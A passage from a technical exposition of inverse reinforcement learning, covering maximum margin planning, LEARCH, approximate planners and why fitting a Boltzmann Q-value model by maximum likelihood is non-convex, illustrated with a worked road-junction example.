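2. Compute g = (1/n) Σ [μᵢ(πᵢ*) − dᵢ] + λw.
3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

Step 1 adds a bonus, called the loss, to the reward of routes that differ from the teacher's. If the planner still chooses the teacher's route, then without the bonus that route's reward exceeds every other route's by at least the required margin. The loss has to be a sum over the states and actions along the route, so that the planner can treat it as part of the reward. Step 2 lowers a feature's weight if the planned routes contain more of it than the demonstrations, and raises the weight if they contain less.

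In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the learner on a single demonstrated path across a satellite image. Depending on the path, it learned to keep to the road or to stay under cover of the trees, and it did the same on a part of the map not used in training. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It typically got 70 to 85% of moves right, but its routes matched the demonstrated ones poorly.

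### How fast it converges

The step size matters because a subgradient step can increase the objective. In the junction example, suppose the loss is 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one, λ = 0.01 and w = 0.5. For the ten riverside trips, the planner with the bonus goes straight on, and for the other ten it takes the riverside street. The average feature difference is (−10 + 2 + 16)/20 = 0.4, so g = 0.405. With α = 1, the next three weights are about 0.10, −0.31 and 0.40. The minimum is at w = 0, and the second step overshoots it and raises the objective from 1.04 to 1.21.

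Ratliff and colleagues prove a bound for any constant step α of at most 1/λ. If ŵ is the minimum and no subgradient in the region around it is longer than C, then after t steps

‖wₜ − ŵ‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − ŵ‖² + αC²/λ

The first term shrinks by a constant factor at each step, but the second remains. The learner therefore quickly reaches a region around the minimum and may keep moving within it. A step size 100 times smaller makes the region's radius 10 times smaller, but the first term then takes about 100 times as long to fade. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the learner converges to the minimum itself, though more slowly.

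Many optimisers choose each step by searching along the current direction for the lowest point. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) warn in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* that this search can stop short of the minimum on a function with kinks. A learner that uses it can therefore stall even on a convex problem, which has no bad local minima, so they fix the step sizes in advance.

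The algorithm can also learn while the robot works. It plans a route on each new map, sees the teacher's route and takes one step. If some weights u would have met every margin on all n maps, and no state's feature vector is longer than 1, then the total loss of the planned routes satisfies

L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖u‖²

With the best choice of λ, the right-hand side becomes 2‖u‖√(n(1 + ln n)). (The 2006 paper omits the 2, which doesn't affect how fast the bound grows.) For ‖u‖ = 1, the average loss per map is at most 0.18 after 1,000 maps and 0.022 after 100,000. This is a regret bound, because it compares the learner with the best fixed weights in hindsight.

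The assumption that u exists is strong. If all the trips in the junction example went along the river, w = 1 would meet every margin. If even one trip went straight on, no value of w would, because the straight road would have to beat the riverside street by at least 1, which needs w ≤ −1, and the industrial street by at least 1, which needs w ≥ 1.

### Why the junction example gives a weight of zero

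With a loss of 1 for any other route, each trip in the junction example contributes one of these terms:

| Demonstrated route | Trips | hᵢ for w from 0 to 1 | hᵢ for w from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 2 | 1 + w | 1 − w |
| Riverside street | 10 | 1 − w | 1 − 2w |
| Industrial street | 8 | 1 + 2w | 1 + w |

The average is 1 + 0.4w for w between 0 and 1, and 1 + 0.7|w| for w between −1 and 0. It rises more steeply when |w| > 1. The regulariser also penalises non-zero w, so the unique minimum is w = 0. All three routes then earn the same reward, and the planner may return any of them. The learner has learned nothing from the 10 riverside trips and 8 industrial ones, even though any positive w would have produced fewer mismatches than any negative w.

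This happens because the industrial trips count double. Raising w makes the riverside street better and the industrial street worse, so an industrial trip falls behind its strongest rival by 2w. For a riverside trip, the strongest rival is the straight road, whose reward stays at 0, so the trip gains only w. With r riverside trips, i industrial trips and s trips straight on, the average hinge term just to the right of zero has slope (s + 2i − r)/n. The learned weight is positive only if

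r > 2i + s

With two trips straight on and λ = 0.01, the 18 turns give these results:

| Riverside trips | Industrial trips | Slope just above zero | Learned w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 13 | 5 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.80 | 1 |

The weight reflects a preference for the riverside street only if the driver takes it on at least 13 of the 18 turns. At 13 or more, the weight is 1 regardless of how strong the preference is.

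The example supports the objection of Ziebart and colleagues about demonstrations that no reward makes clearly better than the alternatives. The learner has found the global minimum of its objective, so the fault lies in the gap between that convex objective and the mismatches it bounds, not in local optima. Researchers have studied the same gap in classification. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) note in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that when all errors cost the same, minimising the margin loss guarantees the best prediction only if one option has a probability of at least a half. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) point out in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* that this seldom happens when the number of options is exponentially large, as it is with routes through a city. Their results allow each option its own score. In the junction example,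 one number sets the scores of all three routes, and the requirement is stricter, since r > 2i + s means that the number of riverside trips must exceed half the total plus half the number of industrial trips.

The result also depends on the loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues' 2021 paper proves that the problem disappears if the loss is a distance along a tree, such as the distance between points on a line. The three routes have features −1, 0 and 1, so suppose the loss is the difference between their features. The loss is then 2 for confusing the two streets and 1 for confusing either with the straight road. The average hinge term becomes 1.9 − 0.1w for w between 0 and 1, and with λ = 0.01 the learned weight is 1. The condition for a positive weight relaxes to r > i + s/2, which the 20 trips meet because the left side is 10 and the right side is 9. A designer could reasonably choose either loss,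 and the driver's behaviour doesn't show which is right.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that slack variables produce an informative, non-zero reward even from imperfect demonstrations. They can, but the junction example shows that they don't always. The original constraints rule out w = 0 because it gives every route the same reward. Slack variables make w = 0 admissible again, with a penalty for the missed margins. In the junction example, this penalty is lower than the penalty for any other w, so the learned reward is zero.

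The learner could instead forbid w = 0 by requiring ‖w‖ = 1. In the junction example, this would leave w = 1, with an average hinge term of 1.4, and w = −1, with 1.7, so the learner would correctly choose 1. But these two points, or a sphere when there are more features, do not form a convex set. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) studies a general version of maximum margin planning, with the same choice between excluding w = 0 and keeping the problem convex. It can drop the requirement ‖w‖ = 1 and keep the problem convex when some weights make every demonstration strictly better than its distinct alternatives. For inconsistent data, it adds slack variables, which allow w = 0 again.

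In 2007 Ratliff and colleagues removed the online guarantee's assumption that some u meets every margin, by adding u's total hinge loss to the right-hand side of the bound. In the junction example this added term is at least 1 per trip for every u. The loss of a trip can never exceed 1, so the online guarantee is uninformative here too.

### Non-linear rewards

A weighted sum of features is often too crude for real terrain. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) presented LEARCH, a family of methods that learn non-linear costs (negative rewards). It was simpler and faster than an earlier extension based on boosting, from *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, 2006). LEARCH plans a route with the loss subtracted from the costs, then labels places on the planned route +1 and places on the teacher's route −1. It fits any standard regression method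 to these labels and adds a small multiple of the result to the logarithm of the cost. This raises costs where only the planned route goes and lowers them where only the teacher's route goes. Taking the exponential at the end keeps every cost positive, as A* requires.

The objective is still convex in the costs themselves, because a route's cost is a sum of the costs along it. It is generally not convex in the parameters that produce them. Suppose the cost is exp(w × feature), the teacher takes a road with feature 0, and the only alternative has feature 1 and loss 1. The hinge term is then

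1 − min(1, eʷ − 1) = max(0, 2 − eʷ)

As w falls, this objective rises towards 2 without ever reaching it, so it can't be convex. It has no bad local minimum, but it is almost flat far to the left, so a learner there would make slow progress. If the regression method is a neural network, there is also no general guarantee of reaching a global minimum.

In practice this can be a good trade. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell compared the exponential form with linear maximum margin planning on a satellite image, using only blurred copies of the image as features. The best linear costs were so nearly uniform that the planner took almost the shortest path. The exponential version needed only six iterations to find costs that reproduced the teacher's behaviour on new terrain. A convex problem guarantees the best answer within a family of rewards, but the linear family here contained no good answer. The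 exponential version also corrects for the units of the features. The linear method favours features with a large range because they need only small weights, which the regulariser penalises less.

By then LEARCH had already worked well in the field. During 2007 and 2008 it became the default way to produce cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot, which used the maps on more than 600 km of monitored driving. On one large site, LEARCH maps gave an average loss of 0.551 on new routes, compared with 0.675 for maps an engineer had tuned by hand.

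Two practical details can remove even the convexity in the costs. First, some planners allow for the robot's width by replacing each cell's cost with a combination of the costs around it. An average keeps a route's cost linear, so the objective stays convex, but a maximum makes it non-convex. Second, to handle noisy demonstrations, the learner may replace the exact route that the teacher drew with the cheapest route in a corridor around it. The fixed term for the teacher's route then becomes a minimum over many routes, which is concave in the costs. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell say that this version can settle on a poor cost function in constructed single-route cases, but that with more than a few demonstrations, all the local minima they reached were satisfactory.

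### Approximate planners

Even with a linear reward, the subgradient method relies on a planner that finds the true maximum. Suppose a faulty planner doesn't search beyond the turn-off in the junction example and always goes straight on. The riverside trips then contribute −1 each to the average feature difference, and the industrial trips +1 each. The computed subgradient is (−10 + 8)/20 + λw = −0.1 + λw, whatever the true slope is. With λ = 0.01 and small steps, the learner settles at w = 10, where the objective is 10, although its minimum is 1. The planner's fault doesn't change the objective, which is still convex, but the learner no longer follows its slope.

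Ratliff and colleagues (2007) show that if each subgradient is wrong by at most a fraction γ of the current objective, the long-run bound on the average loss grows only by a factor of 1/(1−γ). They also show that a planner that always gets at least a fraction η of the best score produces an error of at most 1 − η of that score. As they acknowledge, the second result doesn't establish the condition that the first requires. The planner's error is proportional to the whole score of a route, while the first result needs an error proportional to the objective, which contains only the difference between two scores and may be much smaller.

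Kulesza and Pereira show in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* that the gap between these two results can be serious. They study labelling problems, in which the learner must find the best set of labels instead of the best route. One example combines a popular approximate search with the perceptron, which is the subgradient method without the loss or the regulariser. The weights (1, −1) would label both training examples correctly, but each pass through the data changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), so the learner moves directly away from the solution and never stops.

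The type of approximation matters. A greedy planner considers too few options and may miss the best one. A relaxation allows extra, impossible options, such as half of one route and half of another, and solves the resulting easier problem exactly. The hinge term is then still a maximum of linear functions, so the learning problem remains convex. In *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable*, Finley and Joachims found that relaxations have theoretical advantages over greedy methods in training and are more robust in practice. But Kulesza and Pereira also constructed a problem that equal weights solve perfectly with an exact search but no weights can solve with a relaxation. The relaxed score is never more than 1.5 times the true best, but any weights that meet the minimum conditions for labelling all three training examples correctly also give an impossible half-and-half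 answer a higher score than the correct one.

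## Why is fitting a Boltzmann Q-value model not a convex problem?

Maximum margin planning scores routes but gives them no probabilities, so it cannot describe a driver who prefers one street and still takes the other on some days. The Boltzmann Q-value model can. In each state s, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability

P(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b))

where the sum covers every action b available in s. The inverse temperature β controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach optimal ones.

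In the junction example with w = 1 and β = 1, turning off has a Q\* of 1 and going straight on has a Q\* of 0, so the driver turns off with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. At the fork, the driver takes the riverside street with probability 88%. A trip through the industrial estate is a mistake under this reward, but it still has a probability of 0.73 × 0.12, or about 9%.

Because the reward is linear in w, doubling w doubles every Q\*, which has the same effect as doubling β. It is therefore impossible to tell from the recorded choices alone whether a driver has strong preferences or chooses carefully. The calculations below use β = 1, since any other positive value would only rescale w.

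### Three ways to fit the model

In their 2007 paper, Neu and Szepesvári choose the weights that bring the model's action probabilities closest to the demonstrator's observed frequencies. They minimise

J(w) = Σ_s μ̂(s) Σ_a [P_w(a|s) − P̂(a|s)]²

where μ̂(s) is the share of recorded decisions that fall in state s, and P̂(a|s) is the share of those in which the demonstrator chose a. This is policy matching. A learner could copy P̂ directly, but P̂ is undefined wherever the demonstrator never went. A reward function, by contrast, gives a Q\* for every state.

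Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a whole probability distribution over rewards. They start from a prior, which might express that most states have a reward near zero, and use Bayes' theorem to combine it with the probability of the recorded actions:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

In one step of their analysis, they treat the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Without the denominator, the log-likelihood of the 20 trips would be 18|w| + 2w, which grows without limit as w increases or decreases from zero. Choi and Kim write the denominator out in full in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

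The most direct use is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable:

maximise L(w) = Σ log P_w(a|s) over all recorded decisions

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fit the model by gradient ascent from random starting weights. Their example is one path across a 5 by 5 grid that avoids some puddles on its way to a goal. The path is one of many equally short ones, so a reward for reaching the goal would explain it. But the path becomes more probable if puddles are also worth less than dry ground, so the learner infers that the demonstrator avoided them on purpose.

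The Boltzmann likelihood is still in use. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts it as its model of the demonstrator.

### Where the proof of convexity breaks down

Maximum likelihood would be a convex problem if L were concave, so the proof has to start from how Q\* depends on w. Suppose the demonstrator takes action a in state s and follows a fixed policy π afterwards. The return is w·Φ^π(s,a), where Φ^π(s,a) contains the expected feature totals from that point on. This is linear in w. Acting optimally means using the best policy for the given w, so

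Q\*(s,a) = max over π of w·Φ^π(s,a)

A maximum of linear functions is convex, for the same reason that the hinge objective is. Neu and Szepesvári note the convexity of Q\* in a footnote, and Choi and Kim state it as a theorem. The graph of Q\* is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the optimal policy changes. Q\* for turning off at the junction is the larger of w and −w, which is |w|.

The logarithm of the model's probability has two parts:

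log P(a|s) = βQ\*(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b))

The part after the minus sign is a "log-sum-exp", and it is convex too. For any numbers x_b and y_b, and any t between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality gives

log Σ exp(t·x_b + (1−t)·y_b) ≤ t·log Σ exp(x_b) + (1−t)·log Σ exp(y_b)

A log-sum-exp also increases whenever one of its inputs increases. Each Q\* is convex in w, so the log-sum-exp of the Q\* values is convex in w too.

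The log-likelihood is therefore one convex function minus another. The proof requires both terms to be concave. The negative of the second function is concave, but the first function, βQ\*(s,a), is convex.

This decomposition shows where the usual proof of convexity fails, but it does not by itself prove that the problem is non-convex. A difference of two convex functions can still be concave, and every function with continuous second derivatives can be written as such a difference.

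The proof works at the fork. Each street leads straight to the destination, so the two Q\* values are w and −w, both linear. The log-likelihood of the fork decisions is therefore concave, as in logistic regression, the standard method for fitting the probability of a two-way choice. The log-likelihood of a trip straight on is also concave, since its Q\* is always 0 and its log-likelihood is −log(1 + exp|w|).

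A turn-off is different, because the driver still has a choice to make and the best choice depends on w. Its log-likelihood is

log P(turn off) = |w| − log(1 + exp|w|)

This log-likelihood is −0.31 at w = −1, −0.69 at w = 0 and −0.31 at w = 1. Its graph dips below the chord between the outer two points, so the function is not concave. Maximum likelihood can therefore be a non-convex problem even with a linear reward and a single recorded decision.

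That settles the disagreement with *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in favour of Ziebart and colleagues. Choi and Kim write that their gradient method finds the best reward if the posterior is "convex" and a locally optimal one otherwise, but they don't say which case holds.

### Two peaks for 20 trips

A single turn-off is not enough to trap a learner, because its log-likelihood keeps rising on both sides of zero and so has no peak. All 20 trips together do have peaks. Their log-likelihood is

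L(w) = 18|w| − 20 log(1 + exp|w|) + 2w − 18 log(2 cosh w)

where 2 cosh w is short for exp(w) + exp(−w). The terms with |w| come from the 20 decisions at the junction, where the driver turned off 18 times. The other terms come from the 18 decisions at the fork, where the driver chose the riverside street 10 times and the industrial street 8 times.

For positive w, the slope of L is 20/(1 + exp w) − 18 tanh w, where tanh w is the difference between the model's probabilities for the two streets. The slope falls steadily from 10 and reaches zero near w = 0.46, where L peaks. L has another peak near w = −0.27. Between the two peaks, L has a sharp minimum at w = 0, where its slope jumps from −6 to +10.

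| | w = −0.27 | w = 0 | w = 0.46 | Recorded trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, junction decisions | −11.91 | −13.86 | −10.71 | |
| Log-likelihood, fork decisions | −13.64 | −12.48 | −13.40 | |
| Total log-likelihood | −25.55 | −26.34 | −24.10 | |
| Probability of straight on | 43% | 50% | 39% | 10% |
| Probability of riverside street | 21% | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| Probability of industrial street | 36% | 25% | 17% | 40% |

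The peak at 0.46 is the global maximum, and it makes the 20 trips about four times as probable as the peak at −0.27 does. A learner that stopped at the lower peak would get the driver's preference backwards, predicting more trips through the industrial estate than along the river.

Neither peak fits the data well because the model has only one number, w, to account for two facts: the driver nearly always turns off, and then divides almost evenly between the streets. There are two peaks because we can infer from frequent turning that something beyond the fork is worth having, but not which street has it. Taken alone, the junction decisions fit best when the probability of turning off is 90%, which requires |w| = log 9, or about 2.20, so 2.20 and −2.20 fit them equally well.

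The fork decisions provide only weak evidence on that question. Their log-likelihood has a single peak at w = 0.11, where it is only 0.11 higher than at w = 0. When we add the two parts, the fork decisions move both junction peaks towards zero and make the positive one higher, but they are too evenly split to remove the negative one.

A clearer preference would remove it. With r riverside trips, i industrial trips and s trips straight on, where r is at least i, the lower peak exists whenever

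r < 3i − s

If the driver goes straight on in two trips and turns in 18, both peaks remain when the turns split 12 to 6, but only the correct one remains when they split 13 to 5. A driver who followed the Boltzmann model would not produce the lower peak over many trips, because a w large enough to cause such frequent turning would also cause a much clearer preference at the fork. The false peak in this example therefore comes from the mismatch between the driver and the model.

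With more features, the space of weights divides into regions, and one policy stays optimal throughout each region. Choi and Kim call these "reward optimality regions". Inside a region every Q\* is linear in w, so the log-likelihood is concave there and cannot have two separate peaks. The kinks that break concavity lie on the boundaries between regions. The junction example has two regions, w > 0 and w < 0, with one peak in each. A larger problem may have an enormous number of regions, though most need not contain a peak.

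### How gradient ascent reaches the wrong peak

The regions also make the gradient of Q\* easy to compute. If one policy is optimal at w and there are no ties, the same policy is optimal for all weights close to w. Near w, Q\*(s,a) is therefore w·Φ(s,a), with Φ calculated for that policy, so its gradient is Φ(s,a) and there is no need to differentiate the planner.

Each round of learning takes four steps:

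1. Plan for the current w to get a greedy policy π, which takes an action with the highest Q\* in every state.
2. Find the feature totals that follow each action by solving Φ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ π(b|s′) Φ(s′,b), where the sums run over next states s′ and their actions b.
3. For each recorded decision, compute β[Φ(s,a) − Σ_b P(b|s) Φ(s,b)], and add up the results.
4. Move w a small step in that direction.

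Step 2 calculates the value of a fixed policy, as in ordinary policy evaluation, but with each feature in turn in place of the reward. Neu and Szepesvári prove that this gives the correct gradient except on a set of weights with zero volume. Step 3 compares what follows the chosen action with the average over all available actions.

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) gives two ways to carry out step 2. The first applies the equation repeatedly until Φ stops changing. The second assumes that a small change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged, and solves a set of linear equations. Away from ties, this assumption is true and both methods give the same answer, although the paper calls the second an approximation.

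Suppose the learner in the junction example is at w = −0.2. The greedy policy takes the industrial street at the fork, so Φ is −1 for turning off and 0 for going straight on. The model's probability of turning off is 0.55, so the average of Φ under the model is −0.55. Each of the 18 turns then contributes −1 + 0.55 = −0.45 to the gradient, and each of the two trips straight on contributes +0.55, for a total of −7.00 from the junction decisions.

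The 10 riverside and 8 industrial choices at the fork contribute +5.55 to the gradient, but the whole gradient is −1.45, so the learner moves further from zero, towards a stronger preference for the industrial street. The calculation credits all 18 turns to that street, including the 10 after which the driver took the riverside street, because step 2 follows the greedy policy beyond the fork regardless of what the driver did there.

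A learner that starts at w = −1 with a step size of 0.02 moves to about −0.75, −0.57 and −0.45, and settles at −0.27. With the same step size, it settles at 0.46 from any positive start. If its starting weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it ends with the wrong preference half the time. A step size of 0.1 would, by luck, carry it from −1 across zero in a single step.

Starting from w = 0 doesn't guarantee reaching the higher peak, because the two streets tie there and the planner may return either. If it returns the riverside street, the computed gradient is +10 and the learner reaches the higher peak, but if it returns the industrial street, the gradient is −6 and the learner reaches the lower one. A planner that split ties evenly would give a gradient of +2, which in this example points toward the higher peak.

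Ratia and colleagues restrict the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, and say they can recast their method as convex optimisation. The restriction defines a convex set, but it doesn't make the objective concave. If the features include both the junction feature and its negative, as Syed and Schapire recommend for features of unknown sign, the junction feature's net weight can range from −1 to 1, and both peaks lie inside that range.

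### What natural gradients repair

Neu and Szepesvári were also concerned that many different weights produce the same policy. If two features always occur together, for example, only the sum of their weights matters. The direction of an ordinary gradient step then depends on how the designer encoded the features.

A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy, instead of by how much it changes the weights. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to w. The learner multiplies the ordinary gradient ∇J by a correction:

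natural gradient = (HᵀH)⁺ ∇J

The symbol ⁺ means the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when redundant weights leave HᵀH without an ordinary inverse. With very small steps, any two encodings related by a smooth, reversible change of weights lead to the same sequence of policies.

In their grid-world experiment, the natural gradient method made learning less sensitive to how the features were encoded. After a random linear transformation of the features, the mean error of the ordinary gradient method rose from 0.0011 to 0.0256. The mean error of the natural gradient method was 0.0051 with the original features and zero, to the precision reported, with the transformed ones. This addresses their objection that apprenticeship learning depends on the units of the features.

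Using natural gradients does not change the local optima. The natural gradient is zero only where the ordinary gradient is zero, and elsewhere it still points towards a better fit. In the junction example, HᵀH is a single positive number. Dividing by it changes a step's length but not its direction, so a learner that starts on the negative side and takes small steps stays there.

### Squared errors and smoother values

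Policy matching also has two local optima. For the 20 trips, J has a local minimum of 0.110 near w = 0.52 and another of 0.150 near w = −0.28, and it rises to 0.171 between them at w = 0. The two minima again correspond to different explanations of the frequent turning, and small steps from a negative starting value of w again lead to the wrong one.

J is hardly ever convex, because a function with an upper bound can be convex only if it is constant. The squared differences between two sets of probabilities never add up to more than 2, so J never exceeds 2. The same argument applies to the share of mismatches in maximum margin planning, which is also bounded.

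Neu and Szepesvári (2008) acknowledge in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that policy matching is generally non-convex, except when the demonstrator visits every state and always takes the same action in a given state. The learner can then solve an equivalent quadratic program with linear constraints. The exception applies only to this quadratic program, because the squared loss for a Boltzmann policy is still bounded in this case and so is still not convex.

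Babeş-Vroman and colleagues change the values instead of the measure of fit. They replace the maximum in Q\*, which causes the kinks, with an average of the action values weighted by the model's own action probabilities. With β = 1, the value of reaching the fork is then w·tanh w instead of |w|, which is close to w² near zero and has no kink. The usual planning iteration gives a well-defined answer with this average when there is a time limit, but they leave open whether it always converges without one.

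With smoothing, the log-likelihood for the 20 trips has a single peak, near w = 0.45, and gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches it from either side.

It doesn't always work, however. Suppose the driver has to turn off at two junctions in a row to reach the fork, and going straight on is worth 0 at both. Suppose also that every recorded trip reaches the fork and the trips then split evenly between the two streets. With the smoothed values, the average log-likelihood per trip is −2.08 at w = 0 but −1.98 at both w = 1 and w = −1, so there must be a peak on each side of zero. If the split were 51 to 49 in favour of the riverside street, both peaks would survive, and the one on the negative side would be wrong. The second turn-off adds evidence that one of the streets is valuable, but not about which one.

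Vroman (2014) describes the same algorithm more fully in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary set of weights. Vroman lists among the disadvantages of gradient methods that they can be very slow and that the number of iterations may vary with the size of the problem, but does not list that the answer may depend on the starting weights.

Adding a prior need not remove the lower peak either. A bell-shaped prior centred on w = 0 is flat at its centre, so however narrow it is, it leaves the slopes of −6 and +10 on either side of zero unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues were therefore right to include MAP estimation in their objection. Ramachandran and Amir had made much the same point in 2007, describing the posterior in IRL problems as "typically multimodal" (having several peaks).

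More recent maximum likelihood methods often replace Q\* with values that include a bonus for keeping choices random, as *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) does. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses a model of this kind and assumes that its log-likelihood is concave. That assumption needs checking in each case, because *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that it can fail when actions have random outcomes.

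## When do the local maxima matter, and how can they be avoided?

The false peak in the junction example exists because one weight, w, has to fit two different decisions. Suppose the learner gives the straight road a separate weight, v, so that going straight earns v instead of 0. The fork decisions fit best when 2w = log(10/8), which gives w ≈ 0.11. The junction decisions fit best when |w| − v = log 9, which gives v ≈ −2.09. With these weights the model predicts 10% of trips straight on, 50% along the river and 40% through the industrial estate, which matches the data exactly. The log-likelihood rises from −24.10 to −18.87, and there is no other peak.

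A learner that starts at the old false peak, with w = −0.27 and v = 0, now escapes. The model underestimates how often the driver turns off, so the learner lowers v. This makes turning off more probable and weakens the pull towards a stronger preference for the industrial street. Once v is below about −1.39, the fork decisions outweigh this pull even at w = 0, and small steps can carry w above zero.

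### Why a free reward has no false peaks

The same thing happens in any MDP if the reward may be any function of state and action. Q\* satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected best value afterwards. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max over b of Q(s′,b)]

The formula turns any table of numbers Q into exactly one reward. When γ is below 1, Q is the only solution to the Bellman equation for that reward, so rewards and Q\* tables correspond one to one. The correspondence is continuous in both directions. Changing each reward by at most ε changes each value of Q\* by at most ε/(1−γ), and changing each value of Q\* by at most ε changes each reward by at most (1+γ)ε.

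As a function of Q, the log-likelihood is easy to maximise. Each recorded decision contributes

βQ(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

which is a linear function minus a convex one, and therefore concave. The convex term that spoiled the proof in the previous section, Q\* as a function of the weights, is gone because Q is now the unknown.

Let R be a reward that is not a global maximum, let Q be its table, and let Q̂ be a table with a higher likelihood. By concavity, every other point on the line from Q to Q̂ has a higher likelihood than Q, including points as close to Q as we like. The rewards for those nearby points are close to R and have a higher likelihood, so R is not a local maximum either.

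The problem is still not convex in the reward. In the junction example, setting v = 0 brings back the two-peaked function of w, and a concave function can't have two peaks along any straight line. The false peak is no longer a local maximum, though, because changing v can now increase the function from there.

### What brings the trap back

Restricting the reward to a few features creates the local maxima. In the junction example, the likelihood depends only on the difference in Q\* between turning off and going straight, and the difference between the two streets. With one weight, these differences are |w| and 2w, so they trace a V-shaped path through the plane of possible values as w varies. The likelihood is smooth and has a single peak over that plane, but each arm of the V has its own highest point. The second weight lets the learner reach every point in the plane.

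Rewards that depend only on the state create no false peaks as long as each state has its own free reward, even though there are fewer of them than entries in the table Q. The same argument works with state values in place of Q. If V(s) is the best return from state s, then R(s) = V(s) − γ max over a of E[V(s′)], and this map from V to R is again one to one and continuous. The reward R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels in the Boltzmann formula, and the log-likelihood is concave in V. In the junction example, giving either the fork or the straight road its own reward would remove the false peak.

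A prior can bring back the false peak even when there are enough free weights. Suppose v has a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and w has a flat prior. If the standard deviation of the prior on v is below about 0.83, the prior keeps v close enough to 0 that the false peak returns. At 0.5, for example, there is a false peak near w = −0.08 and v = −0.88. The likelihood is concave in Q, but the prior is on the reward, and a simple prior on the reward can be complicated as a function of Q.

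Giving every state and action its own reward removes the local maxima, but the best fit then merely reproduces how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, which a learner can find by counting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an explicit example for a softer version of Q\*, which replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp. Under this version, every policy is optimal for the reward log p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the policy's own probability of taking action a in state s. Such a reward restates the behaviour without explaining it. A learned reward is meant to help in states the demonstrator never visited, and this requires the same restrictions on the reward that can create local maxima.

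### Sampling instead of climbing

Ramachandran and Amir avoid hill-climbing altogether. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders through the space of rewards and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. It moves on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Choose a neighbouring reward vector at random.
2. Check whether the current optimal policy is still optimal under the new rewards. If it isn't, update it with a few steps of an ordinary planning algorithm.
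3. Move to the new vector if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

Step 2 saves time because most small moves leave the optimal policy unchanged, and Q\* is then a linear function of the rewards. Step 3 lets the walk move to lower values, so it can leave a local maximum. At the end, the learner averages the rewards it visited.

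For the 20 trips, with one weight and a flat prior, 83% of the posterior probability is on positive values of w, and the posterior mean is about 0.35. The density in the valley at w = 0 is nearly half that at the lower peak, so the walk crosses it easily. The learner infers the correct direction of the preference and how uncertain that direction is, which it couldn't determine from either peak alone.

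More data in the same proportions makes the valley harder to cross. With 2,000 trips, the valley is about 10³⁴ times less probable than the lower peak, so a walk that starts on the wrong side and takes small steps will in practice never leave that side. Sampling makes it possible to escape a local maximum eventually, but this can take far too long.

Ramachandran and Amir offer a theorem against this worry. It concerns a uniform prior over rewards between −R_max and R_max, in an MDP with N states. If R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε). The proof relies on a result by Applegate and Kannan about functions that are nearly concave, in the sense that

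f(tx + (1−t)y) ≥ t·f(x) + (1−t)·f(y) − b

where f is the logarithm of the posterior and b measures how far it falls short of concavity. The number of steps grows in proportion to exp(2b), and the proof arrives at

b = 2βN·R_max/(1−γ)

The printed proof relies on the simplification from the previous section, which drops the Boltzmann denominator. It also bounds a sum over recorded decisions by counting states rather than decisions. Both errors can be fixed. With the denominator included, the log-probability of a single decision can vary by at most 4βR_max/(1−γ). For n recorded decisions, b is therefore at most 4nβR_max/(1−γ), and the theorem still holds if R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

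The condition on R_max is a more serious problem, because scaling the rewards changes how randomly the modelled demonstrator behaves. Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition is "not really a restriction", because the learner can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But with 1,000 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/1,000, no two actions can differ by more than 0.02 in Q\*, so a demonstrator with two actions picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time. To keep the original demonstrator, the learner would have to multiply β by 1,000. Since b depends on the product of β and R_max, b would then return to its old size.

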